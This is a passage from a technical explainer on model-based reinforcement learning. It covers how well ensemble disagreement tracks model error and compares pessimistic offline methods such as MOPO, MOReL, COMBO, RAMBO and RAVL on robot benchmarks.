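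### Errors that every member shares

Members trained on the same data with the same architecture can make the same mistakes. Divide each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. If the shared part accounts for a fraction c of the error variance σ², the average of K models has an error variance of

σ²[c + (1 − c)/K].

Adding models shrinks only the second term, which comes from the members' own errors. Disagreement between members also reflects only those errors, so it can't be used to detect the errors they share. If half the error variance were shared in the example with 1,000 crossings, a sprint would still win about 80% of the time, however many models the planner averaged.

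Lutter and colleagues found that replacing a single network with an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball and cup task for networks that predict single outcomes, and raised it by up to 20% on other tasks. Using more than five members brought little further gain. The planner still found plans in which the ball passed through the cup, and they concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

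One plausible reason is that all the members smooth out the bounce in the same way and underestimate the cup's push at the same positions and speeds. The other is that the members disagreed there, but the planner only averaged their rewards, so the disagreement didn't affect its choice of plan. Disagreement increased during some contacts, such as when a simulated finger touched the object it was meant to spin. The published results don't show which reason mattered more.

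The members of some ensembles share parameters as well as data and architecture. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examines a published world model for a four-legged robot, an ensemble whose five members have 89% of their parameters in common. A single network processes the robot's history, and five small output networks turn the result into predictions. If the shared network loses some information about the robot's motion, none of the output networks can recover it.

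### How well disagreement tracks real error

For models that work with joint angles and speeds, disagreement can be a good guide to model error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty measures during rollouts of Hopper, the one-legged robot. The variance across the ensemble followed the model's true error most closely. This variance could be low far from the training data, which can be appropriate because models sometimes generalise well.

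Singh tested separately whether disagreement between the models ranks errors correctly and whether it matches their size. Over 100-step rollouts, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of such a correlation arises because disagreement and error both grow over a rollout, but disagreement also ranked errors better than the step count did.

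The disagreement between members was far too small. If it matched the typical error, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation of the members' predictions. The actual figure was 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. The published code averages the five predictions and feeds the result back to every member, so differences between them never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the 100-step figure rose to 33%. In models that Singh trained, independent members reached 48%, and members that shared most of their parameters reached 42%.

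The disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 to reach 68% at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no fixed multiplier would correct it at both lengths. A penalty tuned for short rollouts would be too weak for long ones. Singh did not train policies with the model, so the test does not measure how much a weak penalty would harm them.

In several recent models that work from images, ensemble disagreement doesn't even rank prediction errors reliably. These ensembles measure disagreement between predicted codes rather than physical states. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three such predictors in the style of DINO-WM on PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. They translated the predicted codes into block positions to compare disagreement with physical error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 one step ahead but 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout.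 When they pooled all the steps, ranking the errors by step number worked as well as ranking them by disagreement.

Planners depend most on error estimates based on disagreement between models when they consider unusual actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) used a simulated cheetah to test five predictors that shared a fixed image encoder. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 for situations and actions from a policy trained on the task, but only 0.03 under random behaviour. Other kinds of model gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 on tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar behaviour, so the weakness varies between models. Khan and Šiljak also found that, by the tenth step, unfamiliar action sequences raised the physical error to 2.6 times its usual level but disagreement to only 1.2 times.

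Most of these tests used actions that weren't selected for high predicted return. A planner that searches for a high average prediction across the ensemble will tend to pick plans whose return several members overestimate, and those members may make similar predictions for them. Disagreement could therefore be a worse guide to errors in the chosen plan than these correlations suggest.

Disagreement can even fall as a rollout becomes less accurate. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of recurrent model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of systems that train policies inside a learned model. In 50-step rollouts started from unfamiliar states on four simulated tasks, disagreement was high at first but soon dropped to the level seen in familiar situations, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing.

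Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards familiar states. A rollout that begins with a cheetah in an odd posture may soon show normal running, which all the members can predict, although the real cheetah would have fallen over. The model also overestimated rewards, possibly because the familiar states came mostly from successful behaviour. The evidence for the drift is mainly two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not proof. Khan and Šiljak did not see this pattern in their models, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps.

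A change in the environment can also cause errors that every member shares. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push, the physical error rose to 2.8 times its previous level, but disagreement among the members fell by 23%. A change in lighting that didn't affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%.

They traced the problem to the predictors not using the block's motion. Each predictor receives three successive images, which together show how the block is moving. But replacing the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removes all signs of motion, barely changed the errors, even on the slippery floor. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while something was pushing it, so using its motion would have done little to improve the predictions. Khan and Šiljak argue that more varied members would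 not help unless those members used motion. Their three members had received only about 5% of the published DINO-WM's training, but the published model did not use the block's motion either.

Even an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty may not measure what a designer cares about. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot driving among fixed and moving obstacles. Disagreement between the models had a correlation of only 0.11 with how close the robot was to a collision. Penalising disagreement steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not necessarily safe, and collisions rose from 26% to 34% of episodes. With 200 episodes per setting, the increase could be partly due to chance, but the penalty clearly did not reduce collisions by much. A penalty from a small network trained on past collisions reduced the rate to 14%.

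A planner may not need several models to estimate uncertainty. Benechehab and colleagues trained a single model that predicts the state's variables one after another, using each predicted value to help predict the next. This lets it learn relationships between variables, such as the sine and cosine of the same joint angle, which a standard network predicts as if they were independent. Their benchmark tasks have no randomness, so the model's predicted variance can serve as an estimate of its error. Policies trained with this model outperformed those trained with ensembles.

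## Penalising uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent collects no new experience during training, so real outcomes cannot correct the model when it overrates an action, and the error remains throughout planning. The planner may update its policy thousands of times against the same wrong prediction, and each update can take the policy further from the data, where predictions are worse. Designers also cannot tune the remedies by testing policies in the real environment.

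In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) tested policy improvement without a safeguard. They fitted a model to a fixed dataset from a partly trained policy, improved a new policy inside the model, and tracked its true return. On three simulated robots, the new policy at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but its performance fell quickly after a few hundred updates. With a safeguard, the same optimiser improved the policy steadily, so a faulty optimiser does not explain the fall.

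The safeguards in this section are forms of *pessimism*. They lower the estimated value of behaviour whose outcome is uncertain given the data.

### From one wrong step to the whole return

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives such a penalty from the *telescoping lemma*, an exact formula for the error in a model's estimate of a policy's return. The lemma comes from a 2018 paper by Yuping Luo and colleagues.

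Imagine running a policy π in the model for the first j steps and in the real kitchen from then on, and call the resulting return Wⱼ. With j = 0 this is the true return J(π), and as j grows it approaches the predicted return Ĵ(π). The model's total error is therefore a sum of small changes:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Each bracket compares two runs that differ in a single transition. W₃ and W₂, for example, both use the model for the first two steps and reality from the fourth step on, so only the third step differs. Write V(s) for the true return that the policy earns from state s onwards. Swapping the real transition for the model's changes the return, before discounting, by

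G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) under the model) − (average of V(s′) in reality).

Suppose the robot takes a corner fast. A full cup after the corner is worth 8 points and a spilled one nothing. If the model gives a 5% chance of a spill and the true chance is 30%, then G = 7.6 − 5.6 = 2, so this one error inflates the predicted return by 2 points. Adding up all the steps gives the lemma:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ γᵗ⁺¹ × (average of G at step t).

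The averages run over the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model, which a planner can generate without any real trials. But nobody can compute G itself, because it depends on the true dynamics. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and the effective horizon h, so

|G(s, a)| ≤ h × δ(s, a),

where δ(s, a) is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities. At the corner, δ is 0.25. With a horizon of 10, the limit is 2.5, slightly above the actual error of 2.

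Now suppose someone supplies a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than δ(s, a). The penalised reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γh.

At every step, the penalty is at least as large as the amount by which the model's error can inflate the return. The policy's penalised return J̃(π), which is its return in the model with rewards r̃, is therefore a lower bound on its true return:

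J̃(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy π.

J̃ may underestimate a policy's performance, but it cannot overestimate it. In the earlier bound, the regret was at most the model's error for the chosen plan minus its error for the best plan. With the penalty, the error for the chosen plan cannot be positive, so the regret of a planner that maximises J̃ is at most the amount by which J̃ underestimates the best plan's performance.

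To see how large that amount can be, write U(π) for the discounted sum of u along a policy's rollouts in the model. The penalty lowers the policy's return by λU(π), and the model itself may already have underrated the policy by up to λU(π). For the policy π̂ that the planner chooses and any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

If π is the policy that collected the data, the model is probably accurate along its path, so U(π) is small and the planner should do about as well as π or better. If π is the best possible policy, the guarantee is strong only if the model is also accurate along that policy's path.

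### Where theory and practice part

The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, including those missing from the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset can't establish this and that the heuristic they use instead has no theoretical guarantee. Each network in their ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next state, and u is the largest spread that any network predicts.

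Yu and colleagues also replace the proof's λ with a number that the designer chooses. For γ = 0.99 the proof's λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point in the transition probabilities would reduce the reward by 0.99 points, nearly the largest possible reward for a step. With that penalty, a planner would avoid almost every action unless its model were almost perfect. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if u understates the model's error and a smaller one if u overstates it, but a designer with only a fixed dataset has no direct way to tell which is true.

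The way a network is trained can also make its predicted spread a poor estimate of its error. Singh found an example in the code for the four-legged robot's world model. The training loss there is the squared distance between the true outcome and a random sample from the predicted bell curve. On average, this equals the squared error of the curve's centre plus the curve's variance, so the network can always reduce the loss by predicting a narrower curve. In the published model, the average predicted spread was 1,827 times smaller than the average error. A penalty based on that spread would have been close to zero everywhere. The robot's developers used disagreement between networks instead.

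*WOMBET* (2026) still relies on the proof's assumption. It applies the same penalty in model predictive control and describes the result as a provable lower bound on the true return, provided that the ensemble's uncertainty is everywhere at least as large as the model's error.

### What caution costs

The example with 1,000 crossings shows the benefits and drawbacks of a penalty. The 990 familiar crossings have a true return of 10 and are predicted with noise of 0.1, while the ten unfamiliar sprints have a true return of 8 and are predicted with noise of 3. Suppose the planner knows these noise levels and subtracts λ times the noise from each predicted return.

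With λ = 1, a sprint loses 3 points and a familiar crossing 0.1. To win, a sprint now needs a lucky error of about 5.2 points, up from 2.3. In the last column of the table, the planner instead compares the 990 familiar crossings with a single unfamiliar plan that is truly worth 15 and also has noise of 3.

| λ | Chance that a sprint wins | Average true return with the ten sprints | Chance of refusing the plan worth 15 |
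|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 8.2 | 6% |
| 1 | 34% | 9.3 | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 9.9 | 65% |

At λ = 2, the penalty prevents almost all the harm from the sprints, but the planner usually rejects a plan that is 5 points better than any other. The net benefit depends on how often unfamiliar plans are excellent. If the robot faced either the ten sprints or the single excellent plan, λ = 2 would do better on average than no penalty as long as the excellent plan came up in less than about 38% of cases.

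Even here, the penalty does not guarantee a lower bound. Normally distributed noise is more than one standard deviation above its mean about 16% of the time, and more than two above about 2% of the time. The planner has ten sprints to choose from, and so ten chances of meeting such an error.

The table also assumes that the planner's noise estimates are exact. Suppose the estimate is right for the familiar crossings but only 1 for the sprints, a third of the true value. At λ = 2, the planner would then choose a sprint about 59% of the time instead of 3%. A larger λ could compensate, but the designer would have to know that the estimate was too low.

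### Ending the rollout where the model is unknown

Kidambi and colleagues use a cut-off instead of a graded penalty. Their method, MOReL, classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, again in total variation distance. When an imagined rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT. It stays there permanently and receives the lowest possible reward at every step.

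MOReL ends a rollout at the first unknown step, so the planner loses all the reward that would have followed, while MOPO only subtracts a penalty for that step. Suppose a shortcut crosses one unfamiliar spot and then returns to familiar floor, and the model predicts that it is worth 10 points more than the usual route. If the penalty at that spot is 6 points, a planner using MOPO takes the shortcut. A planner using MOReL never takes it if the spot counts as unknown. However, a large overestimate of the reward beyond the unknown spot can outweigh MOPO's penalty. This can't happen with MOReL, because the rollout ends before reaching that reward.

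MOReL's guarantee has a similar form to MOPO's. Let rewards lie between −R and R, and let T be the number of steps before the best policy π\* first reaches an unknown pair in reality. If the planner finds the best policy in the altered model and knows how episodes start, then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4γh²αR + 2hR × (average of γᵀ).

The second term is the loss from poor data coverage. The gap between any two policies is at most 2hR. With γ = 0.99, the term equals 74% of this maximum if the best policy leaves the known region after 30 steps, and 5% if it leaves after 300. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss of this size, up to a logarithmic factor. If the best behaviour passes through states that the data do not cover, the data may not contain what a planner needs to find it.

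The first term covers errors inside the known region, and it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible gap once α is above about 0.005, so the guarantee is uninformative unless the model is extremely accurate throughout that region.

In practice, nobody can certify α either. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and treat a pair as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold the designer chooses. If all four networks share an error, the pair counts as known and keeps its reward, so the planner can exploit the error as freely as it could without MOReL.

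As the theory predicts, the return in the altered model never rose far above the true return during training in their experiments. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. The simulated one-legged hopper reached a return of 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 2,354 with data from random behaviour. For the four-legged ant, the returns were 3,663 and 1,001.

### Lowering values instead of rewards

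In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) doubted that neural networks can reliably estimate a model's error. They compared MOPO's error estimate, u, with the true error on two tasks where a simulated robot has to do something its data do not show. u predicted the error poorly. Their own method, COMBO, does not use such an estimate.

COMBO works on the value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training normally moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. COMBO adds a further quantity for the training to minimise:

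β × (average Q over what the policy does in the model − average Q over the dataset).

Minimising it lowers the values of imagined behaviour and raises those of recorded behaviour. When Q is a simple table, each update lowers Q(s, a) by

β × (ρ − d) / m.

Here ρ is the state-action pair's share of the policy's imagined steps, d is its share of the dataset, and m is its share of the training mixture. Suppose the mixture is half real and half imagined steps. A careful step that makes up 30% of the data and 10% of the imagined steps has m = 20%, so each update raises its value by β. A sprinting step that makes up 30% of the imagined steps and never occurs in the data has m = 15%, so each update lowers its value by 2β.

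The formula does not measure the model's error, so with this mixture every step absent from the data loses 2β, even if the model predicts it perfectly. MOPO would barely penalise an accurate prediction if u were a good estimate of that error. COMBO lacks this advantage, but it does not depend on u being right.

A large enough β guarantees that the average learned value at the start of an episode is no higher than the true average, but individual values can still be too high. How large β has to be depends on the amount of data and the model's error, so the unknown error now affects the choice of β instead of u. To choose β without real trials, Yu and colleagues train with a few settings and keep the one that gives imagined behaviour the lowest values relative to recorded behaviour.

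COMBO adapts *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states. Since COMBO also trains on imagined states, it can learn behaviour that passes through states outside the data. In one test, a simulated arm had to learn to close a door using data from policies trained to open it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, compared with 66% for MOPO, 43% for MOReL and 37% for CQL.

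### Planning against the worst plausible model

Robust planning is a more general form of pessimism. The planner considers every model that fits the data and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over policies π the minimum over plausible models M of J_M(π),

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in model M. In the earlier example with three models, the lowest predictions were 2 for the sprint and 9.8 for the familiar crossing, so a robust planner walks.

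Three models poorly represent the full range of dynamics that the data allow. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, instead train a model to be as unfavourable to the policy as the data permit. In their theory, a model is plausible if its predictions are close, on average over the recorded transitions, to those of the best-fitting model. The true dynamics satisfy this condition with high probability. When they do, a policy's lowest return under any plausible model is a lower bound on its true return, and the policy with the highest lower bound does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

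Their method, RAMBO, first fits a model in the usual way and then alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy on short rollouts in the current model.
2. Change the model so that this policy earns less in it, while the model still predicts the recorded transitions.

The second step minimises

λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions).

To lower the policy's value, the algorithm compares each imagined outcome with the value expected for that action, using the difference r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a). It then makes better-than-expected outcomes less probable and worse ones more probable. The recorded transitions keep the model's predictions for careful crossings from changing much. Because the log contains no sprints, the model's predictions for sprinting have no such constraint, so it gradually predicts more spills and the policy learns to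 avoid sprinting.

This gradual change may have an advantage over COMBO. Rigter and colleagues compared the two methods on a toy task where each action was a single number and the data covered several separate ranges of actions. COMBO's penalties created dips in the value function between those ranges from the beginning, and a policy that improves in small steps could get stuck beside a dip. RAMBO starts with an optimistic model, so its policy had a better chance of moving between ranges before the dips formed. Over 20 runs, RAMBO's average reward was 1.49 and COMBO's was 1.41.

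RAMBO also departs from its theory in practice. It uses a small fixed λ, 0.0003 or zero, and does not enforce the limit on how far the model may move from the best fit. The trained model is therefore not guaranteed to be the worst plausible one, or even to be plausible. If the algorithm did find the true worst case, the resulting policy could be far too cautious, because the theory places almost no limit on how badly an action missing from the data might turn out.

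### Results on the standard benchmarks

From 2020 to 2022, researchers compared these methods mostly on D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning. Its scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. The table shows averages of the results that Rigter and colleagues published in 2022. The first four rows cover three simulated robots: a half cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. In the last row, an ant-like robot navigates mazes. "Imitation" means copying the recorded behaviour.

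| Data | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | RAMBO | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 14.6 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 24.4 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Partly trained policy | 39.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 66.5 | 23.9 |
| All experience from training that policy | 58.9 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 20.5 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 25.2 | 85.9 | 99.1 | 81.8 | 102.3 | 51.4 |
| Mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 |

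No method was best on every kind of data. Methods that plan in a model did best on poor or varied data, where going beyond the recorded behaviour can help most. With expert data, model-free CQL scored slightly higher than COMBO and much higher than the rest.

In the mazes, model-based methods did badly, and MOPO and MOReL scored zero on all six datasets. Rigter and colleagues suggest that such methods may be too aggressive and run into walls. If so, the pessimism was too weak where the dynamics change abruptly, much as in the ball and cup task.

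The comparison is not entirely even. MOReL's scores match those in its own paper, so Rigter and colleagues probably did not train every method side by side. They also tried three settings of RAMBO on each dataset and reported the one that performed best in the real environment, though offline learning is supposed to work without such tests. When they chose the setting from the learned values alone, RAMBO's average over the first four rows fell from 68.9 to 65.5, close to the averages of about 64 for MOReL, COMBO and CQL.

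Removing RAMBO's adversarial training lowered that average to 57.9. So the pessimism helped, but a model with short rollouts and no pessimism still did fairly well. On some datasets, λ = 0 was the best of the three settings.

In the MOPO paper, Yu and colleagues tested different penalties on four tasks. Two use all the experience collected while training a policy for the same task. In the other two, the data come from robots that learned to run forwards, but the new task is to jump or to run at a 30-degree angle. The table shows average returns, with standard deviations across training runs.

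| Penalty | Half cheetah | Walker | Half cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| The model's true error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |

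On the half cheetah's original task, the penalty made the results more consistent but no better on average. On the two new tasks it was decisive, as one would expect if exploitation is worst where the policy has to leave the data. (The enormous spread for jumping without a penalty means that some runs worked and others failed completely. A closely related method without a penalty averaged 2,971 on that task, so failure was not inevitable.)

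A penalty equal to the model's true error did only slightly better on one task and no better on the other. This fits poorly with the COMBO paper's finding that u predicts the error badly on the same jumping task. Together, the two results suggest that penalties may work partly for reasons other than showing where the model is wrong.

Pessimistic policies could still outperform the best episode in their data, but not on every task. Under the new reward for jumping, the best recorded episode would have scored 1,809, less than half of MOPO's result, and COMBO later reached 5,309. When the ant had to run at 45 degrees, MOPO averaged 2,571, while the best recorded episode scored 3,169. At 90 degrees, MOPO averaged −503 and the best recorded episode scored 839.

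### On a walking robot

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used MOPO's penalty for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that has to walk at a commanded speed. Singh later examined their world model. The penalty is λ times the disagreement among five small output networks. The policy trains on 4,096 imagined robots at once, each for 100 steps per round.

The researchers first compared different values of λ. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, colliding with things or not walking at all. At 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made only small, useless movements, because the model can predict standing still well. A value of 1 worked best. The useful range was narrow, and they found it by testing policies outside the model. They list the need for careful tuning among the method's limitations.

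Li and colleagues then trained a policy on about an hour of data from the real robot, roughly 180,000 transitions, without a physics simulator. The policy walked on the robot, which they describe as the first time a walking policy learned this way had worked on hardware. All the data came from a competent controller and contained no falls or collisions. They attribute much of the success to this, because the model only had to be accurate within a narrow range of behaviour. The result is a single demonstration, and it doesn't show how the policy would have performed without the penalty.

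Singh's measurements also suggest that MOPO's proof does not explain this success. The disagreement was too small to meet the proof's conditions even one step ahead, and the λ of 1 is far below the roughly 99 that the proof would require for rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty steered the policy away from doubtful predictions without providing a lower bound on its return.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the setup in simulation. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Raising λ narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated reward but also lowered the imagined reward, so the narrower gap alone is not evidence that the policy walked better.

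### Learning what the data leave open

A pessimistic planner can miss a good option indefinitely. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. All the data come from one machine, which pays out half the time. When an ensemble is trained on these data, its members' predictions differ about ten times as much for the unseen machine, so a planner with a large enough λ always picks the familiar one, even if the other pays out every time.

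Their alternative is to give the policy a memory of what has happened so far and train it to do well on average across all the models in the ensemble. The unseen machine is better in some models and worse in others, so the policy learns to try it a few times and then settle on whichever machine pays more. This policy earns slightly less than a pessimistic one if the unseen machine is worse, but much more if it is better.

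The example favours this approach because a bad try uses up only one of 100 plays. A robot that breaks by falling down the stairs on its first attempt cannot use what it has learned. The approach also needs at least one model in the ensemble to be roughly right about the unseen option, which is hard to ensure if the models share errors.

Ni and colleagues' full method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods across 33 benchmark datasets and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. NEUBAY does not penalise uncertainty, but it still ends a rollout when disagreement between the models passes a threshold. Its rollouts typically run for 64 to 512 steps, compared with two or five for RAMBO.

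## Whether pessimism works for the reason given

The usual argument for pessimism in offline learning is that the planner exploits the model's errors. If this were the only reason for pessimism, a planner would need less of it with a better model and none with a perfect one. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving the planner a perfect model.

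### Offline methods with a perfect model

Most offline methods that penalise uncertainty train on short rollouts from recorded states, as Janner and colleagues' MBPO does. Sims and colleagues kept this procedure and the rollout length, but replaced the learned model with the simulator that had produced the data. This perfect model leaves no uncertainty, so the penalties drop to zero and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical.

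The table compares RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose, with MOBILE, a 2023 method that had some of the best scores at the time. MOBILE's penalty depends on how much the models in an ensemble disagree about the value of the next state. Each figure is an average over three D4RL datasets.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
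|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

When trained with the true dynamics instead of a learned model, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets. The walker barely learned anything, although every transition it trained on was correct.

Sims and colleagues conclude that all existing offline model-based methods fail in this way, but the test does not support so broad a claim. COMBO lowers the learned values directly, so its safeguard would remain even with a perfect model. MOReL, as Ni and colleagues point out, can run rollouts of up to 500 steps, so it does not depend on the short rollouts that turn out to cause the failure. An engineer with a perfect model would also have no reason to keep rollouts short. The result is still a serious problem for the standard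 account, because it shows that something other than model error can make these methods fail.

### Values that no rollout corrects

Suppose the coffee robot can be in four places, A, B, C and D. It can only stay where it is or move one place forward. All the recorded data come from A, so every imagined rollout starts there. Each rollout lasts three steps. In one rollout the robot goes A → B → C → D. In another it waits first and goes A → A → B → C.

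The value function learns from the separate transitions in these rollouts. For each one, training moves the value of the action towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The target therefore contains another estimate from the same value function, a practice called *bootstrapping*. It works if training also corrects that second estimate.

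1. The transition A → B updates the value at A, using the value at B as part of the target. B → C does the same for B, and C → D for C.
2. C is the last state of the second rollout, but the first rollout continues from C to D. Training therefore corrects the value at C.
3. D is three steps from A, so a rollout can reach it only on the last step. No rollout ever continues from D, so training uses the value at D as a target but never corrects it.
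4. The network still outputs some value for D, and that value is arbitrary. If it is too low, the policy stays away. If it is too high, the error passes back to C, B and A, and the policy heads for D.

Suppose waiting at A earns 1 point per step, which is worth 100 points at γ = 0.99, while moving earns nothing and D is a dead end worth 0. If the network happens to rate D at 150, moving on seems to be worth 148.5 from C, 147 from B, and 145.5 from A. The robot therefore heads for D and loses the 100 points it would have earned by waiting at A.

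The overestimate can also keep growing. One network computes all the values, so raising the value at C tends to raise the value at D. If the network always rated D 2% higher than C, each update would multiply the value at C by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. A thousand such updates would multiply it by about 17,000, without any reward.

Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state, one that rollouts can reach on their last step but no earlier, whatever the policy. In ordinary online learning, the robot would go to D, act there and discover that it is a dead end. A perfect model would also predict the dead end, but no rollout runs the model from D.

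### Evidence for the explanation

To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane and the model is exact. Rollouts start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a real episode lasts 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to move toward places it had never visited. After about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states, the estimated values grew without limit, and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

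They then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4% of the states used in training, and it solved the problem completely. Because they changed nothing else, the result is strong evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the collapse in this task.

The benchmark tasks are too complex for such a repair, so the evidence there is less direct. Without a penalty, the procedure can also collapse with a learned model, and when it did, estimated values rose above 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, so the model would have to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify such values, but the rewards that the policy collected in the model stayed below 10. On the three datasets that Sims and colleagues report, these rewards averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96, compared with true rewards of 5.01, 2.44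 and 3.96.

Inflated rewards therefore cannot explain the explosion. The check is less informative about milder exploitation, because a few steps give a policy little time to reach states where the model is badly wrong. The collapse isn't inevitable, since half cheetah kept most of its score with the true dynamics and RAMBO still did fairly well without its adversarial training.

### Pessimism about values

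RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, has no penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics. It trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ × (the lowest of Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′), …)

Where training corrects the values, the estimates agree and taking the lowest changes little. At B, they might range from 146 to 148 if the true value were 147. At D, they are all arbitrary and might range from −80 to 150, so the target uses −80 and training doesn't steer the policy there. RAVL also trains the value functions to differ, because taking the lowest estimate wouldn't help if all ten made the same mistake. In the simple task, they disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

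On the benchmark, RAVL worked about equally well with the learned model and the true dynamics. Across all twelve D4RL robot datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3 with learned models, and MOBILE averaged 80.0. When Sims and colleagues switched to the true dynamics, they retuned the setting that controls the differences between RAVL's value functions, whereas MOBILE had no penalty left to tune. That gives RAVL some advantage, but hardly enough to explain a 90-point gap on the walker.

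Sims and colleagues suggest that, if edge-of-reach states are the main problem, penalties for model uncertainty helped by accident. Model uncertainty tends to rise with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. In their measurements, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 with the disagreement between value functions. Those correlations are modest, so the overlap probably explains only part of the benefit. The idea does fit an odd result in the MOPO paper, where a penalty equal to the model's true error worked little better than a penalty based on a rough estimate of it.

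### What this leaves of model exploitation

In both accounts, an optimizer finds an estimate that is too high and acts on it. They disagree about which estimate is wrong. A planner that uses short rollouts predicts return in two parts:

(discounted rewards over k imagined steps) + γᵏ × (estimated value of the last state)

With γ = 0.99 and five steps, γᵏ is 0.95. If every step earned the same reward, the value function would supply 95% of the predicted return and the model's own rewards only 5%. Short rollouts expose the planner less to the model's errors but more to the value function's.

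The finding does not apply to every case of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controllers trained on whole imagined games and had no value function to exploit. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, which included the ball and cup, replacing the learned model with the true simulator nearly eliminated the overestimates, so those planners were exploiting the model. The opposite happened with MOBILE.

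Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for the standard benchmarks are unusually accurate, which lets the edge-of-reach problem dominate, and that it may occur together with model error elsewhere. In their experiments with camera images, they combined RAVL with a penalty for model uncertainty because performance was worse without it, which suggests that both problems were present.

Designers therefore face a dilemma, which *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes. Short rollouts require many updates from biased value estimates, and the bias builds up over a long task, but with long rollouts the model's errors build up instead.

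### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, accepts long rollouts and drops the penalty. Instead of planning for the worst plausible model, it tries to

maximise over policies π the average over plausible models M of J_M(π).

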